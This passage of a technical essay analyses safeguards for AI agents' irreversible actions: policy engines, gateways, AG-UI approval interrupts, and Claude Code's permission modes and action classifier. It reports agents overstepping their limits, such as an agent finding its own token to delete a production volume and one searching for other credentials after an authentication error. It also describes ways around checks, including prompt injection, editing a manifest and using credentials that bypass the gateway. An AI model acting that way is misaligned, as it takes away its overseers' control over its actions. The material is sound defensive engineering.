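| Deny | `volume.environment` is "production" | The default applies, which is also "deny" | A production volume labelled "staging" goes to a reviewer, or straight to deletion if it also appears among the session's own volumes |
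| Escalate | `volume.environment` is "staging", and the volume is absent from `session.created_volumes` | No environment: "deny". No list: "escalate" | A staging volume labelled "production" gets "deny", which costs time but no data |
| Allow | `volume.environment` is "staging", and the volume is in `session.created_volumes` | No list: "escalate" | The runtime deletes somebody else's volume without asking |

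If the runtime resubmits the call after an approval, the snapshot also needs to show who approved it and for which volume. Otherwise, an approval for one volume could be used for another.

The source of each field matters as much as its presence. At PocketOS the agent was working on a task in staging, but the volume it deleted held production data. If the runtime had taken the environment from the task, it would have supplied "staging", and the engine would have correctly returned "escalate" for that input. A reviewer who saw a request to delete a staging volume might well have approved it. The runtime should get the environment from the cloud provider's records. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* draws the same distinction with a discount rule, where the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model can't alter, while the order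 size comes from the model's tool call.

The runtime should be similarly careful with the list of created volumes, adding an identifier only when a creation call succeeds and never because the model claims to have made the volume. Even if the list is accurate, a colleague may have since moved data onto the new volume, so a more careful policy would also require that nobody else has written to it.

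Omissions are harder to reason about than the table suggests, because their effect depends on whether the engine or only the policy reads the missing field. If the manifest points the engine to a nonexistent location for the tool's name, the engine reports an error and denies the call, as the tutorial demonstrates. If only the policy reads the field, a Rego condition on it normally fails without an error, so the rule doesn't apply and the policy returns its default. The default in this example is "deny", so the runtime doesn't delete the volume. With the email tutorial's default of "allow", the runtime would delete a production volume whenever it failed to supply the environment.

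Microsoft's bank policy has a smaller version of this gap, because it treats any record without a risk tier as "standard". The engine's guarantee doesn't help here, so whether an incomplete snapshot fails closed depends on whoever writes the policy.

### Stateless, deterministic, fail closed

Microsoft claims three properties for the engine, and each is narrower than it sounds.

The engine is stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one call that could influence a later verdict. This makes policies easy to test, because a developer can save a snapshot with the expected verdict and rerun it after every change. However, the runtime has to store all the state. The launch post gives the example of an access token for the chat service Slack, which is harmless for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. To let the policy detect this danger, the runtime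 must label the document as confidential, keep track of the label, and submit it with every later call. The policy can then compare the label with the clearance that the manifest gives the Slack tool.

ACS thus makes it possible to catch a harmful series of individually permitted calls, which the toolkit couldn't do before, but the runtime has to keep track of the session's history. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, argues that engines that evaluate each request in isolation cannot enforce rules that depend on history. That seems right about the engine alone, but ACS includes the history in the request. Such a rule is therefore only as reliable as the runtime's record of the session.

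Second, the engine is deterministic, by which Microsoft means that the same manifest, snapshot, mode and "dispatcher outputs" always produce the same verdict. Dispatcher outputs include the answers of any classifier or model judge, so the verdict can still change if a judge rates the same deletion as safe on Monday and dangerous on Tuesday.

An auditor would need the stored snapshot and the judges' answers to reproduce a verdict under ACS. By default, the engine's logs omit the tool's arguments and the judges' answers to avoid recording secrets and personal data. This is a reasonable default, but an organisation that wants to replay decisions has to store the full record elsewhere and protect it.

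Third, the engine fails closed. It returns "deny" when the manifest is broken, policy evaluation fails or a replacement is invalid. Each of these denials carries a reason code that ordinary policies may not use, so an operator can tell a malfunction from a denial by policy.

The May draft for the earlier engine requires it to deny an action after any unexpected error, including errors in communicating with outside policy services. But the draft also has the engine skip any service that returns an error message. If they all do, the engine applies the default action, which is "allow" unless someone has changed it. The result of an outage could therefore depend on whether the outside service crashed or returned an error message.

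### Calls that never reach the engine

All three properties concern only calls that the runtime submits to the engine. The engine does not check calls that the runtime never submits, and a check has no effect if the runtime ignores the verdict.

Microsoft's software kit gives developers two ways to connect a tool. The `run_tool()` function gets the verdict and runs the tool only if the verdict permits it. The `evaluate_intervention_point()` function returns the verdict to the developer's code, which must act on it. The second way is more flexible but riskier, because the checkpoint won't block any actions if the developer forgets to check the verdict.

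Perhaps more often, nobody connects the tool at all. In Microsoft's bank demonstration, the server-side authorization check for deposit accounts was sound and had passed its tests, but services added later for loans, brokerage and client records did not call it. On 72 test prompts, the agent broke the authorization rule in 8% of cases. A stricter prompt reduced this to 6%, and a shared ACS rule reduced it to zero. Microsoft ran the test on its own demonstration agent with synthetic cases, and with so few prompts the difference between 8% and 6% is one or two conversations. The missing calls to the check are the more useful finding, because ordinary tests of the original check would have kept passing.

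The remedy is to let the agent call tools only through the function that requests a verdict, and to refuse calls to any tool the policy doesn't cover. A new loan service would then fail visibly on its first day instead of running unchecked.

ACS's conformance tests check that the .NET and Rust versions of the kit return identical verdicts for the same snapshots, which is good evidence that a manifest can move between them. They don't test whether a particular company's application submits every deletion or obeys a "deny". *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), an individual's draft that the IETF has not adopted, separates the stages between a decision and its effect. One component decides to stop an activity, another sends the instruction, and the enforcement point that receives it may apply it, refuse it or fail to apply it.

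Configuration can also leave an agent unchecked. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* says that before ACS, the toolkit allowed every action if no policy was loaded, yet the dashboard could still show the agent as "governed". Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* adds that rules that match on tool names miss a tool registered under an unexpected name. For both problems, Microsoft recommends a strict mode that refuses any action that no rule permits, and commands that report which policies are in force.

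Microsoft credits these findings to Periculo, which tested the toolkit from outside. They are the closest we have to an independent assessment, but they concern the older design. ACS is in public preview, its manifest format is at version 0.3.1-beta, and Microsoft warns that details may change before general release. The published measurements come from Microsoft. Its documentation page also has endorsements from about a dozen partner companies, none of which include test results.

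### In the agent's process or at a gateway

Developers usually load ACS as a library inside the agent's own application. There it can check things that never cross a network, such as the prompt, the model's response and calls to local functions, and the runtime can easily give it the conversation history.

The drawback is that the check runs on the same machine as the agent, so an agent that can run commands there may be able to edit the manifest unless the operating system prevents it. Microsoft describes the toolkit as "application-layer middleware" and recommends containers and network restrictions beneath it. The policy also doesn't apply to a process that never loads the library. Aviatrix, a partner with network firewalls to sell, correctly points out that an agent from another vendor can reach the same tools without going through the check.

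A gateway moves the check out of the application. ACS can work this way too, and agentgateway (2026) describes running Microsoft's toolkit behind a proxy. The best documented example is a competing product, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Once an administrator attaches a policy engine to AWS's gateway, the gateway blocks every call that no policy permits. If one policy permits a call and another forbids it, the call fails. The gateway also omits tools that the policies would always refuse from the list it gives the agent.

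An agent can bypass this checkpoint if it finds a token of its own, as the one at PocketOS did, so AWS's argument that the model cannot get around it holds only for traffic routed through the gateway. To prevent this, the storage service must accept only deletion requests made with the gateway's credential, and the agent must not be able to read that credential.

A gateway also has less information. Under AWS's rules for ordinary Cedar policies, the only context a policy can read is the tool's input, though it can also test who the user is. For `delete_volume`, that input is an identifier, which doesn't show whether the volume is in production. The company could offer a separate deletion tool for each environment, each with a credential that works only there. Adding an "environment" argument to the existing tool would be a mistake, because the model would fill it in.

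AWS added a second language, Dogwood, for rules about a session's history. The gateway records the session's requests, responses and errors, whereas ACS relies on the runtime to report them. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives the example of an agent that may transfer money only to an account returned by an earlier lookup in the same session. Dogwood could enforce the third deletion rule the same way, by permitting `delete_volume` only if an earlier creation call returned the same identifier. Because the gateway keeps the record, a buggy runtime couldn't add volumes to it by mistake.

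The caller still chooses the session's identifier, so it can start a new session with an empty history. This is harmless for the volume rule, because a new session contains no creation record and the gateway refuses the deletion. But a limit of three deletions per session would reset, and AWS warns developers not to treat such limits as security controls. A hard limit has to depend on something the caller can't change, such as a quota at the storage service.

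Temporal conditions, which depend on past events, have other drawbacks. InfoQ (2026) reports that they can take longer to evaluate as the event log grows, and that AWS's tools for mathematical analysis don't work on them. For ordinary Cedar policies, those tools can prove that a rule never permits anything or that two rules conflict. A company that wants that assurance for its deletion rules would do best to avoid temporal conditions in those rules where it can.

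AgentCore's gateway returns "allow" or "deny" and has no equivalent of "escalate". AWS represents an approval as an earlier event in the session. The gateway denies the call until that event appears in the record, and the agent must then retry it.

In AWS's example of a single-use approval, the policy permits a transfer if no other transfer has finished since the approval. Agents often send several calls at once, and InfoQ notes that a policy that is correct for sequential calls can fail for parallel ones. Two transfers that start together could both pass on a single approval, since neither has finished when the gateway checks the other. A rule that counts requests instead of completed transfers should catch the second, because the gateway records each request when authorizing it. For deletions, the policy can also require the approval to name the volume, so that a second call on the same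 approval could only target the volume the reviewer had already agreed to delete.

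## The AG-UI interrupt protocol: pausing for approval and resuming

When a policy holds a call for approval, the runtime has to keep the call until the reviewer answers, which may be in ten seconds or the next morning. If the reviewer approves, the runtime has to run that exact call, only once, and only if running it still makes sense. The Agent User Interaction Protocol (AG-UI), an open standard for messages between an agent and the application its user sees, has rules for the pause, which it calls an interrupt, and for the answer. These rules cover in detail how to match answers to calls, but they don't cover who may approve a call or whether the action is still right hours later.

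### Ending one run and starting another

An agent that follows AG-UI does not keep a connection open while someone decides. According to AG-UI's *Interrupts*, the run ends at the pause, and the answer starts a new run in the same thread, which is the protocol's name for a conversation. For a held tool call, this works as follows:

1. The runtime sends the client (the application that the user sees) the proposed tool call with its arguments.
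2. It sends the messages and any other state needed to resume.
3. It ends the run with an interrupt. This contains an ID, a reason and the ID of the held call. It can also contain a message for the reviewer, the expected format of the answer and an expiry time.
4. The client shows the request to a reviewer and collects the decision.
5. The client starts a new run, whose input gives the interrupt's ID and the decision.
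6. If the reviewer agreed, the runtime executes the call and reports the result under the call's original ID.

The state has to go first because the interrupt comes in the run's last event, so there is no later chance to send it.

The runtime must return an error if an answer arrives after the expiry time, refers to an interrupt the runtime can't match, or leaves another open interrupt unanswered. It must do the same if the user sends a new message without answering. Checking the answer's format is optional, which seems too lenient for irreversible actions. A runtime should treat anything other than explicit approval as a refusal.

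The interrupt identifies the held call but doesn't have to repeat its arguments. CopilotKit's *Interrupt-based*, a guide to connecting Microsoft's Agent Framework to a web page, explains that the Python version includes the arguments in the interrupt but the .NET version does not. A client can look them up by the call's ID. If the client shows only the interrupt's message, the reviewer may see "Approve running delete_file?" without learning which file.

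Support for the rules also varies. AG-UI lists the agent framework LangGraph as compatible, but the LangGraph integration sends these structured interrupts only if the developer turns them on, because older clients stop resuming when they receive one.

### Saved state

A saved state lets a paused run continue, but it doesn't check anything. An agent can save its state after every step without ever asking for approval. A runtime can also hold a call without storing anything on the server. TanStack's *Overview* describes a design for its web development library in which the browser sends back the full message history with the answer, and the server rebuilds the paused step from that history.

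A server that keeps the saved state only in memory loses it when it restarts. CloudWeGo's *Eino Human-in-the-Loop Framework* uses memory in its example but recommends a shared database in practice, so that a different machine can resume the run. Losing the state is inconvenient but safe if the runtime follows AG-UI's rule on unmatched answers, because an approval that matches no open interrupt produces an error and the action doesn't happen.

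The code may also change during a long pause. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to its Agents SDK (a kit for building agents), recommends storing a version number with the saved state and resuming each run with the version that started it. Otherwise, the runtime could carry out a refund using different code from the version running when a manager approved it. OpenAI leaves developers to build this themselves. The guide also warns that the saved state includes the application's own data, so any secrets in that data are stored too.

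### Replaying a run and restoring it

A runtime can resume a run either by rebuilding it from its messages and state (replay) or by restoring a suspended process where it stopped. AG-UI allows both and requires them to produce the same observable behaviour.

Replay repeats a side effect if the stored history doesn't record that it already happened. When the history contains a completed tool call and its result, the runtime can reuse the result. But ordinary code that ran before the pause may have left no record, in which case the runtime runs it again.

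LangGraph has this problem even though it saves its state. It divides an agent's work into steps called nodes. According to current documentation from LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, a resumed node restarts from its beginning rather than from the line where it paused. Suppose a node creates a credit note, asks for approval and then pays the refund. When the approval arrives, the node starts again and creates a second credit note. If the node asked two questions in a row, it would create three.

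LangChain advises developers to put side effects after the pause, put them in their own node, or make them idempotent, so that repeating them doesn't change the result. In a thread on the company's forum, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, developers complained that splitting nodes felt like "ceremony forced by the runtime". They had found an internal flag that becomes true when a run resumes, but it also becomes true when LangGraph retries a failed step. Splitting the node is tedious, but it is safer because developers can't rely on the flag to determine whether the earlier code has finished.

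Restoring a suspended process avoids the extra credit notes, but not every duplicate. If the server crashes after paying a refund but before recording the payment, the latest saved state still shows the refund as unpaid. LangChain gives the same warning about code that runs after approval. Payments therefore need their own protection against duplicates, however the runtime resumes.

### A refund approved six hours later

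A demonstration by Microsoft (2026) holds refunds for an operator, who sees the tool's name and arguments. Suppose a customer pays a $10,000 invoice and then cancels one item that cost $4,800. At 09:00, a support agent proposes refunding the $4,800, and the runtime holds the call. At 13:00, a colleague who doesn't know about the request refunds $1,800 by hand after the customer calls. At 15:00, a finance manager approves the original request.

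If the runtime now runs the stored call, the customer receives 6,600 dollars for a 4,800-dollar item. The payment service will probably accept the refund, because 8,200 dollars of the invoice remain refundable. The approval is genuine and the arguments are the same, but the reason for the refund has changed.

To catch this, the runtime needs a record of what the manager approved and a set of checks just before it pays:

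| Item | In the approval record | Check just before payment |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | `refund_invoice` | The held call uses the same tool |
| Arguments | Invoice 1182, 4,800 dollars, original card | Every argument is identical |
| Requester | The support employee the agent is working for | The employee may still request refunds |
| Approver | The finance manager, as identified by login | The manager may approve 4,800 dollars and is not the requester |
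| Expiry | 17:00 the same day | That time has not passed |
| Facts behind the decision | Nothing refunded on this invoice | Still nothing refunded |

At 15:00 every check passes except the last. LangChain recommends re-reading outside facts such as prices, stock and policy after a long pause, before making any change. The runtime should also resubmit the call to the policy engine, because the refund policy may have changed since 09:00.

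The safer course is for the runtime to refuse the call, tell the agent why, and let it propose a new refund for the manager to consider. Although a manager who agreed to 4,800 dollars would presumably agree to less, paying the remaining 3,000 could be a mistake because the colleague may have settled the whole complaint for 1,800.

Another refund could still go through in the short time between the last check and the payment. Preventing this requires the check and the payment to happen as one operation. For example, the company could require every refund on an invoice, including those made by hand, to take the same lock first.

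Suppose the manager approves a new request for 3,000 dollars. The runtime sends it to the payment service, but the connection drops before a reply arrives. The runtime can't determine whether the payment went through. If the first attempt worked and the runtime retries, the customer gets another 3,000 dollars, and the total reaches 7,800.

An idempotency key prevents this. Before the first attempt, the runtime creates the key, a unique identifier for the refund, and saves it with the approval. It has to send the same key with every attempt, because a new key each time would give no protection. The payment service stores the key with the result of the first request. If the key arrives again, the service returns the stored result and doesn't pay a second time. Services often delete old keys, so if the runtime retries days later, it should first check whether the refund already exists.

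The key would not have prevented the colleague's 1,800-dollar payment, because it reached the payment service as a separate request. Preventing that mistake required the check on the invoice.

AG-UI also requires the runtime to handle receiving an identical answer twice without harm, as when a reviewer double-clicks "approve". The rule doesn't cover two different answers to one interrupt, such as an approval followed by an approval with edits. The runtime should accept only the first answer, and the key should be tied to the interrupt so that a changed answer doesn't get a new one.

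Duplicate execution has happened in practice. In *Human-in-the-loop approvals*, a developer guide written partly with AI tools, Sattiraju (2026) describes a bug in agents hosted on Microsoft's Foundry service. The approved tool ran correctly once, then ran again on a later, unrelated turn without a new request for approval. Sattiraju traced the fault to the hosting layer by calling the hosted agent directly. This is one developer's account, but the bug report was still open in July 2026. For a refund, an idempotency key stored with the approval would have made the second run harmless, as long as the tool reused that key instead of generating a new one on each run.

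### Who may approve

AG-UI's answer has no field for the approver. Whoever is using the client can answer, often the person who gave the agent the task. Their approval helps confirm that the agent understood the request, but it doesn't show that they have authority to spend $4,800. A company that wants a second person involved, as Amazon did after the Kiro outage, has to add that requirement itself.

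Microsoft states in its security guidance for AG-UI that the protocol has no built-in authorization, and advises against letting browsers or mobile apps connect directly to the agent's server. A trusted server should sit between them, identify the user and build the protocol's messages. That server can then take the approver's name from the login session. In an example in Genkit's *Agent interrupts*, the client sends the approver's email address as part of its answer, and the address is unverified until the server checks it against a login.

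The finance manager will usually not be in the support employee's chat. LangChain describes a good arrangement for this case, in which the agent submits the request to a separate approval system, saves the job's ID and pauses. When someone resumes the run, the runtime treats this only as a sign that a person has come back, and looks up the decision in the approval system. If the manager hasn't answered, the runtime pauses again without submitting a second job. Resuming the run therefore doesn't let the support employee approve the request.

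### Where the approval record belongs

The runtime has to read approvals from a record that the model can't write to. If an approval were a message in the conversation, the model could generate the sentence "the manager has approved this refund" by mistake. It could also find that sentence in a customer's email and take it as true. The agent's tools can't have write access to the approvals database either, because the agent could use them to add an entry.

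The client shouldn't be able to change the record either. In the .NET tutorial of Microsoft's *Human-in-the-Loop with AG-UI*, the server reconstructs the approved call, including its arguments, from the message history that the client returns, but doesn't compare these arguments with the agent's original proposal. If a bug or a deliberate edit has changed the history, the server could run a call that nobody reviewed.

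The remedy is to keep the original call on the server and compare each answer with it. Genkit, Google's agent framework, checks each answer against the session's history and won't rerun a tool if its input has changed. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's release notes, lists a similar fix in Python version 1.26.0 that ties approvals to stored calls, although it's unclear whether this applies outside the framework's experimental security features.

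A server that keeps no state can also use a signature. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a demonstration for the Model Context Protocol in which the server gives the client a signed value to return with the answer, so that any copy of the server can continue the work. The server can use the signature to detect tampering, but not to tell whether the client has already used the value, so a server that pays refunds still needs a record of used approvals.

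AG-UI's *Specification*, an unratified draft of version 1.0, forbids applications from presenting an action as user-approved when it was not. It also states that the protocol can't enforce this rule.

### Edits, refusals and silence

In the pattern AG-UI recommends, a reviewer can edit a call's arguments when approving it. The edited arguments replace the originals completely, so if the manager's client sends back only a new amount, the invoice number is lost. AG-UI also doesn't resend the call with its new arguments, so an auditor who reads only the original call will see 4,800 dollars even if the manager changed it to 3,000. The audit trail has to combine the proposal, the edits and the result.

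The runtime should evaluate an edited call from the beginning, as it would a new call. If a reviewer accidentally changes 4,800 to 48,000, the policy engine has never judged the new amount, and the reviewer may not have authority to approve it. LangChain goes further for requests managed by an outside approval system and requires a new job if the request changes.

Developers can easily mistake a refusal for an approval, because AG-UI marks an answer "resolved" in both cases and puts the decision inside the answer. Code that treats "resolved" as "approved" would, for example, pay refunds that a manager had refused. AG-UI uses "cancelled" when the reviewer abandons the request.

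The choice between refusing and cancelling also affects what the agent does next. In CopilotKit's integration, a refusal goes back to the agent, which can explain it to the user or suggest something else, while a cancellation ends the run. After a refusal, the model may propose the same call again. Releasebot lists a change to Microsoft's .NET samples that gives the model an explicit reason not to retry. This probably helps, but the model may not follow the instruction. A runtime can record the refusal and block an identical call.

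If nobody answers, LangGraph waits indefinitely. AG-UI lets the runtime set an expiry time but doesn't require one. A deadline of a few hours is sensible for a refund that depends on the state of an invoice, and after that the runtime should treat silence as a refusal.

While an AG-UI interrupt is open, every new input on the thread must include an answer to it, but the client is not allowed to send an answer after the expiry time. Read literally, these rules leave the conversation stuck if an interrupt expires unanswered. Developers need to decide how an expired interrupt closes, for instance by having the runtime mark it as refused.

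### Several held calls at once

An agent may propose several refunds together. AG-UI requires one response that covers all the open interrupts from a run, with a separate decision for each, so a $20 refund may have to wait for the finance manager's decision on the $4,800 one. Because a late answer produces an error, the earliest deadline in the group effectively applies to all of them.

OpenAI allows partial answers: the calls with a decision go ahead, and the run pauses again for the others. CloudWeGo also allows this, but a component that gets no answer has to raise its interrupt again to keep its state. Partial answers are more convenient if the calls are independent. If two refunds concern the same invoice, the runtime has to repeat the invoice check before each one, because the first payment changes the facts that the second depends on.

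The runtime also has to match each answer to the right call. LangGraph can match answers by ID when separate branches pause together, but LangChain warns that LangGraph matches them by order within a single node. If the node rebuilds its list of refunds after the pause and the order has changed, the manager's approval of one refund could apply to another.

Frequent requests put pressure on reviewers to approve in bulk. OpenAI's kit lets a reviewer approve a tool for the rest of the run, and the saved state keeps that approval. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, a guide to an open-source kit from AWS, describes a "trust" response that approves later calls to the same tool for the rest of the session. Both approvals cover the tool regardless of its arguments, so trusting the refund tool after a $20 refund would also permit a $4,800 one. Strands lets developers list tools that must always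 prompt for approval, and any tool for irreversible actions belongs on that list.

### What Microsoft's and OpenAI's frameworks leave to the developer

In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a developer marks a tool as needing approval in the tool's definition. Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* shows the Python setting `approval_mode="always_require"` and the .NET wrapper `ApprovalRequiredAIFunction`. When the model proposes a call to that tool, the framework ends the run and returns a request with the tool's name and arguments. The developer's code collects a decision and passes it back in a new run.

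OpenAI's equivalent is `needsApproval`, which can be a fixed setting or a function that checks the call's arguments. A company could use the function to require approval only for refunds above $500. When a call needs approval, the kit pauses the run and returns a list of pending calls.

Both frameworks stop the marked call until an answer arrives. The developer has to write the step that asks the reviewer, check who is answering and whether they have the authority, set a deadline, recheck the invoice and prevent a second payment. One of Microsoft's Python samples contains a placeholder that approves every request, with a comment telling the developer to replace it. If a developer copies the sample and overlooks the comment, every marked call will be approved without review.

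The connection to the user's screen can also fail. Sattiraju found that for Python agents served over AG-UI, developers must both mark the tool as requiring approval and turn on confirmation in the code that wraps the agent. With hosted agents, the standard AG-UI adapter handled the approval locally and never passed it on. The reviewer clicked "approve" and got a normal reply, but the tool didn't run. This failure is safe in that no unapproved action runs, but it can leave a customer waiting for a refund that was already approved.

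Sattiraju recommends testing that an approved call runs once, a refused call never runs, and later messages in the same conversation don't run it again. The test should check the affected record, such as the invoice, because the conversation looked normal in both of Sattiraju's hosted cases.

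## Claude Code: permission rules and a classifier before each action

People who have to approve dozens of tool calls a day tend to stop reading them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, therefore hands most approvals to a second model, a classifier. Written rules settle some calls, and reads and ordinary edits are allowed. The classifier decides most of the rest before they run. For irreversible actions, this works only if the classifier can judge whether anyone could undo the action in that setting and whether the user has already agreed to it.

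### Six permission modes

A permission mode sets what Claude Code may do without asking. Anthropic documented six of them in November 2026:

| Mode | What runs without asking | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads in the working directory and read-only commands | The user decides |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands, including deletion, inside the working directory | The user decides |
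| Plan | Reading and exploring | No edits until the user approves a plan; the classifier or the user reviews other commands |
| Auto | Reads, and edits inside the working directory | The classifier decides |
| Don't ask | What Manual allows, plus calls that the user's rules approve in advance | Claude Code refuses |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few checks still prompt or refuse |

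Accept-edits mode lets Claude delete project files as well as edit them without asking, so it needs more caution than its name suggests. A deleted file may be unrecoverable if it was never committed to version control.

Claude Code doesn't enforce plan mode's ban on edits in a terminal session that the user started with bypass mode available. The prompt still tells Claude to plan first, but any edit it attempts will run. Like Lemkin's freeze at Replit, plan mode is then only an instruction in the prompt.

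Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for the Team plan, with Enterprise and API users to follow within days. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, announced it as the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. In an update on 22 October, Anthropic said that most Claude apps on those plans would get the same default the following week. By November, auto mode was the default on every plan for terminal sessions in recent versions of Claude Code, except in organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health data. Users and administrators can still choose a different mode.

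### From tool call to verdict

In auto mode, a proposed call goes through these steps until one of them settles it:

1. Claude Code compares the call with the rules that the user, the project or the organisation has written. It looks for a matching deny rule, then an ask rule, then an allow rule.
2. If no rule matches, Claude Code approves reads, and file edits inside the working directory.
3. The classifier reviews what is left, which is mostly shell commands, network requests and calls to outside tools.
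4. If the classifier blocks the call, Claude receives the reason, usually the name of a rule, and can look for another way to do the task.

In step 1, the order in which rules are checked matters more than how specific they are. In Anthropic's example, a deny rule for every AWS command also blocks a harmless listing command that an allow rule names exactly. This will sometimes be annoying, but it prevents a careless allow rule added later from overriding a deny rule.

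An organisation can also run its own program, called a hook, before the prompt. A hook can block any ordinary call, but its approval doesn't override a deny or ask rule. In applications built with Anthropic's software kit, hooks come first, followed by deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules and finally the application's own approval function.

Step 2 rests on the assumption that edits inside the project can be undone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, explains that these edits skip the classifier because the user can review them through version control. That's reasonable for a file with a committed copy, but for any other file the user depends on a backup or on Claude Code's own undo feature.

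Inside the project, the classifier still reviews writes to Git's internal data, shell startup files and most of Claude Code's own configuration, even if an allow rule matches. An agent that could freely edit these files could loosen its own permissions or leave behind code that runs later, so reviewing the edits covers part of what Anderson meant by tamper-proof.

### Checks that remain when prompts are off

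Anthropic intends the bypass mode for containers and virtual machines where the agent can't damage anything important. Several checks apply even there, though people can switch some of them off:

| Check | In bypass mode | Ways to switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Deny rules | Block the call | Remove the rule; on some personal setups, an installed extension can approve the call anyway |
| Ask rules for particular commands | Prompt the user | The same |
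| Outside tools that the organisation has set to "ask" | Prompt the user | Change the organisation's setting |
| Deletion of the whole disk, home directory or working directory | Prompts the user or refuses | A launch setting removes the prompt in this mode |
| PowerShell's own deletion command, aimed at system folders | Refuses without asking | None; it applies in every mode |
| Review of writes to protected files | Doesn't apply | The mode itself switches it off |
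| The classifier | Doesn't run | The mode itself switches it off |

Claude Code's check on deleting whole directories specifies what happens when nobody answers, which AG-UI leaves to the developer. In auto and bypass modes, the terminal prompt shows a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers in that time, Claude Code refuses the deletion and continues the run. After three unanswered prompts in a session, it refuses further deletions of this kind without asking, until the user sends another message.

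Like any list of prohibitions, this check can miss some commands, as Anthropic warns. It recognises only two deletion commands and a fixed set of important directories. In bypass mode, a command it misses runs like any other. Anthropic therefore recommends a sandbox, where the operating system can refuse a write regardless of which command attempted it. The sandbox still leaves the working directory exposed, because Claude needs to write there.

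### What the classifier receives

In the March article, Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and go beyond what the user wanted, misjudge what a resource is, follow instructions planted in something it has read, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the classifier for overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had seen both inside the company. In one case, an agent got an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. The agent at PocketOS found its token in much the same way.

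The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and Claude's tool calls, apart from simple lookups such as file reads. Claude Code leaves out Claude's prose and tool results.

Removing the prose keeps Claude's justifications from influencing the classifier. An agent that has decided to delete a branch may well have written that the branch is obviously its own, and that claim could lead the classifier to approve the deletion. Removing the tool results keeps out web pages and files that might contain planted instructions. If a file contains an instruction to post the user's passwords to some address and Claude tries to do so, the classifier can block the call without reading the file, because the user didn't ask Claude to post them.

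Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When it received everything, it did worse on real overeager actions, perhaps because Claude's framing influenced it. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the classifier lacks some of the facts it needs to judge an action. If Claude cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked up the identifier or made it up. Claude Code itself now checks the repository before running a command that could discard uncommitted work, and reports to the classifier whether there is any. Organisations can add other facts through a hook.

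Claude has to read tool results, unlike the classifier, so a separate filter scans them first and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it is told to block if in doubt and gives a one-word answer. Most calls pass this stage and run immediately. If a call is flagged, the second stage gets the same input with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. The second stage takes more computation, but it runs only on flagged calls and can reuse most of the processing from the first.

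Claude can also delegate work to subagents. Inside a subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything in it appears to be authorised by the user. The classifier therefore reviews the delegated task before the subagent starts, when it can still compare the task with what the user wrote.

### Whether the user's words cover the action

The classifier always applies "hard" blocks first, and nothing the user writes can lift them. The built-in hard block covers sending private data outside the user's trusted systems. The classifier then applies "soft" blocks for destructive actions such as force-pushing, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. A soft block does not apply if a listed exception covers the action or if the user has directly and specifically described it.

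A general request such as "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, but "force-push this branch" does. "You can force-push" alone names the action but not the branch, so the push stays blocked. An approval normally covers one action, unless the user has made it a standing permission. Anthropic also has the classifier treat a question such as "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order.

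The default rules judge irreversibility by the setting as well as the command. The last column gives the likely reason for each:

| Blocked by default | What changes the verdict | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session | The user asks for that specific deletion | The files may hold work that nobody can recreate |
| Deleting a database or similar resource that Claude didn't create in the session | The user names the resource | It may belong to someone else |
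| Amending a commit that Claude didn't make in the session | The user asks for that specific change | The commit is somebody else's work |
| Deleting files in a shared temporary folder by pattern or age | Claude names a specific path | Other programs may be using the files |
| Deleting a whole folder through a variable whose value doesn't appear in the conversation | Someone writes out the exact path | Nobody can tell what the command would delete |

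Whether Claude created a file during the current session is a rough proxy for ownership. Losing a file that Claude made an hour ago usually means losing an hour's work at most. The proxy fails if a colleague has since put something valuable in the file, as it does for storage volumes that an agent created itself.

It is also harder to apply without tool results. By default, Claude may delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the session. But a computing cluster often assigns a job's identifier in its reply, which the classifier doesn't receive. Unless a hook supplies that information, the classifier can't verify that the identifier in the deletion request belongs to the job in the creation request.

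A rule added in a later version blocks Claude from amending any commit it has already pushed to a shared repository. Changing only the message of a commit from the same session is still allowed. Amending a pushed commit can't be exactly undone in Waghmare and Sufi's sense, because colleagues may have already based work on the original commit.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

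| Test set | Measure | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the system usable by reducing mistaken blocks. Stage one alone would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 real calls, and the second stage let all but about 40 of them through. In a session with 100 reviewed calls, stage one's 8.5% false-block rate would produce eight or nine mistaken blocks on average, while the combined rate of 0.4% gives about a one-in-three chance of at least one.

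The price is a higher miss rate. On the overeager actions, it rises from 6.6% to 17%, or about 9 of 52. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, so the true figure for actions like these could be about one in eleven or nearly one in three. (The 6.6% can't come from a single run, since no whole number of cases out of 52 gives it. It is presumably an average over several.)

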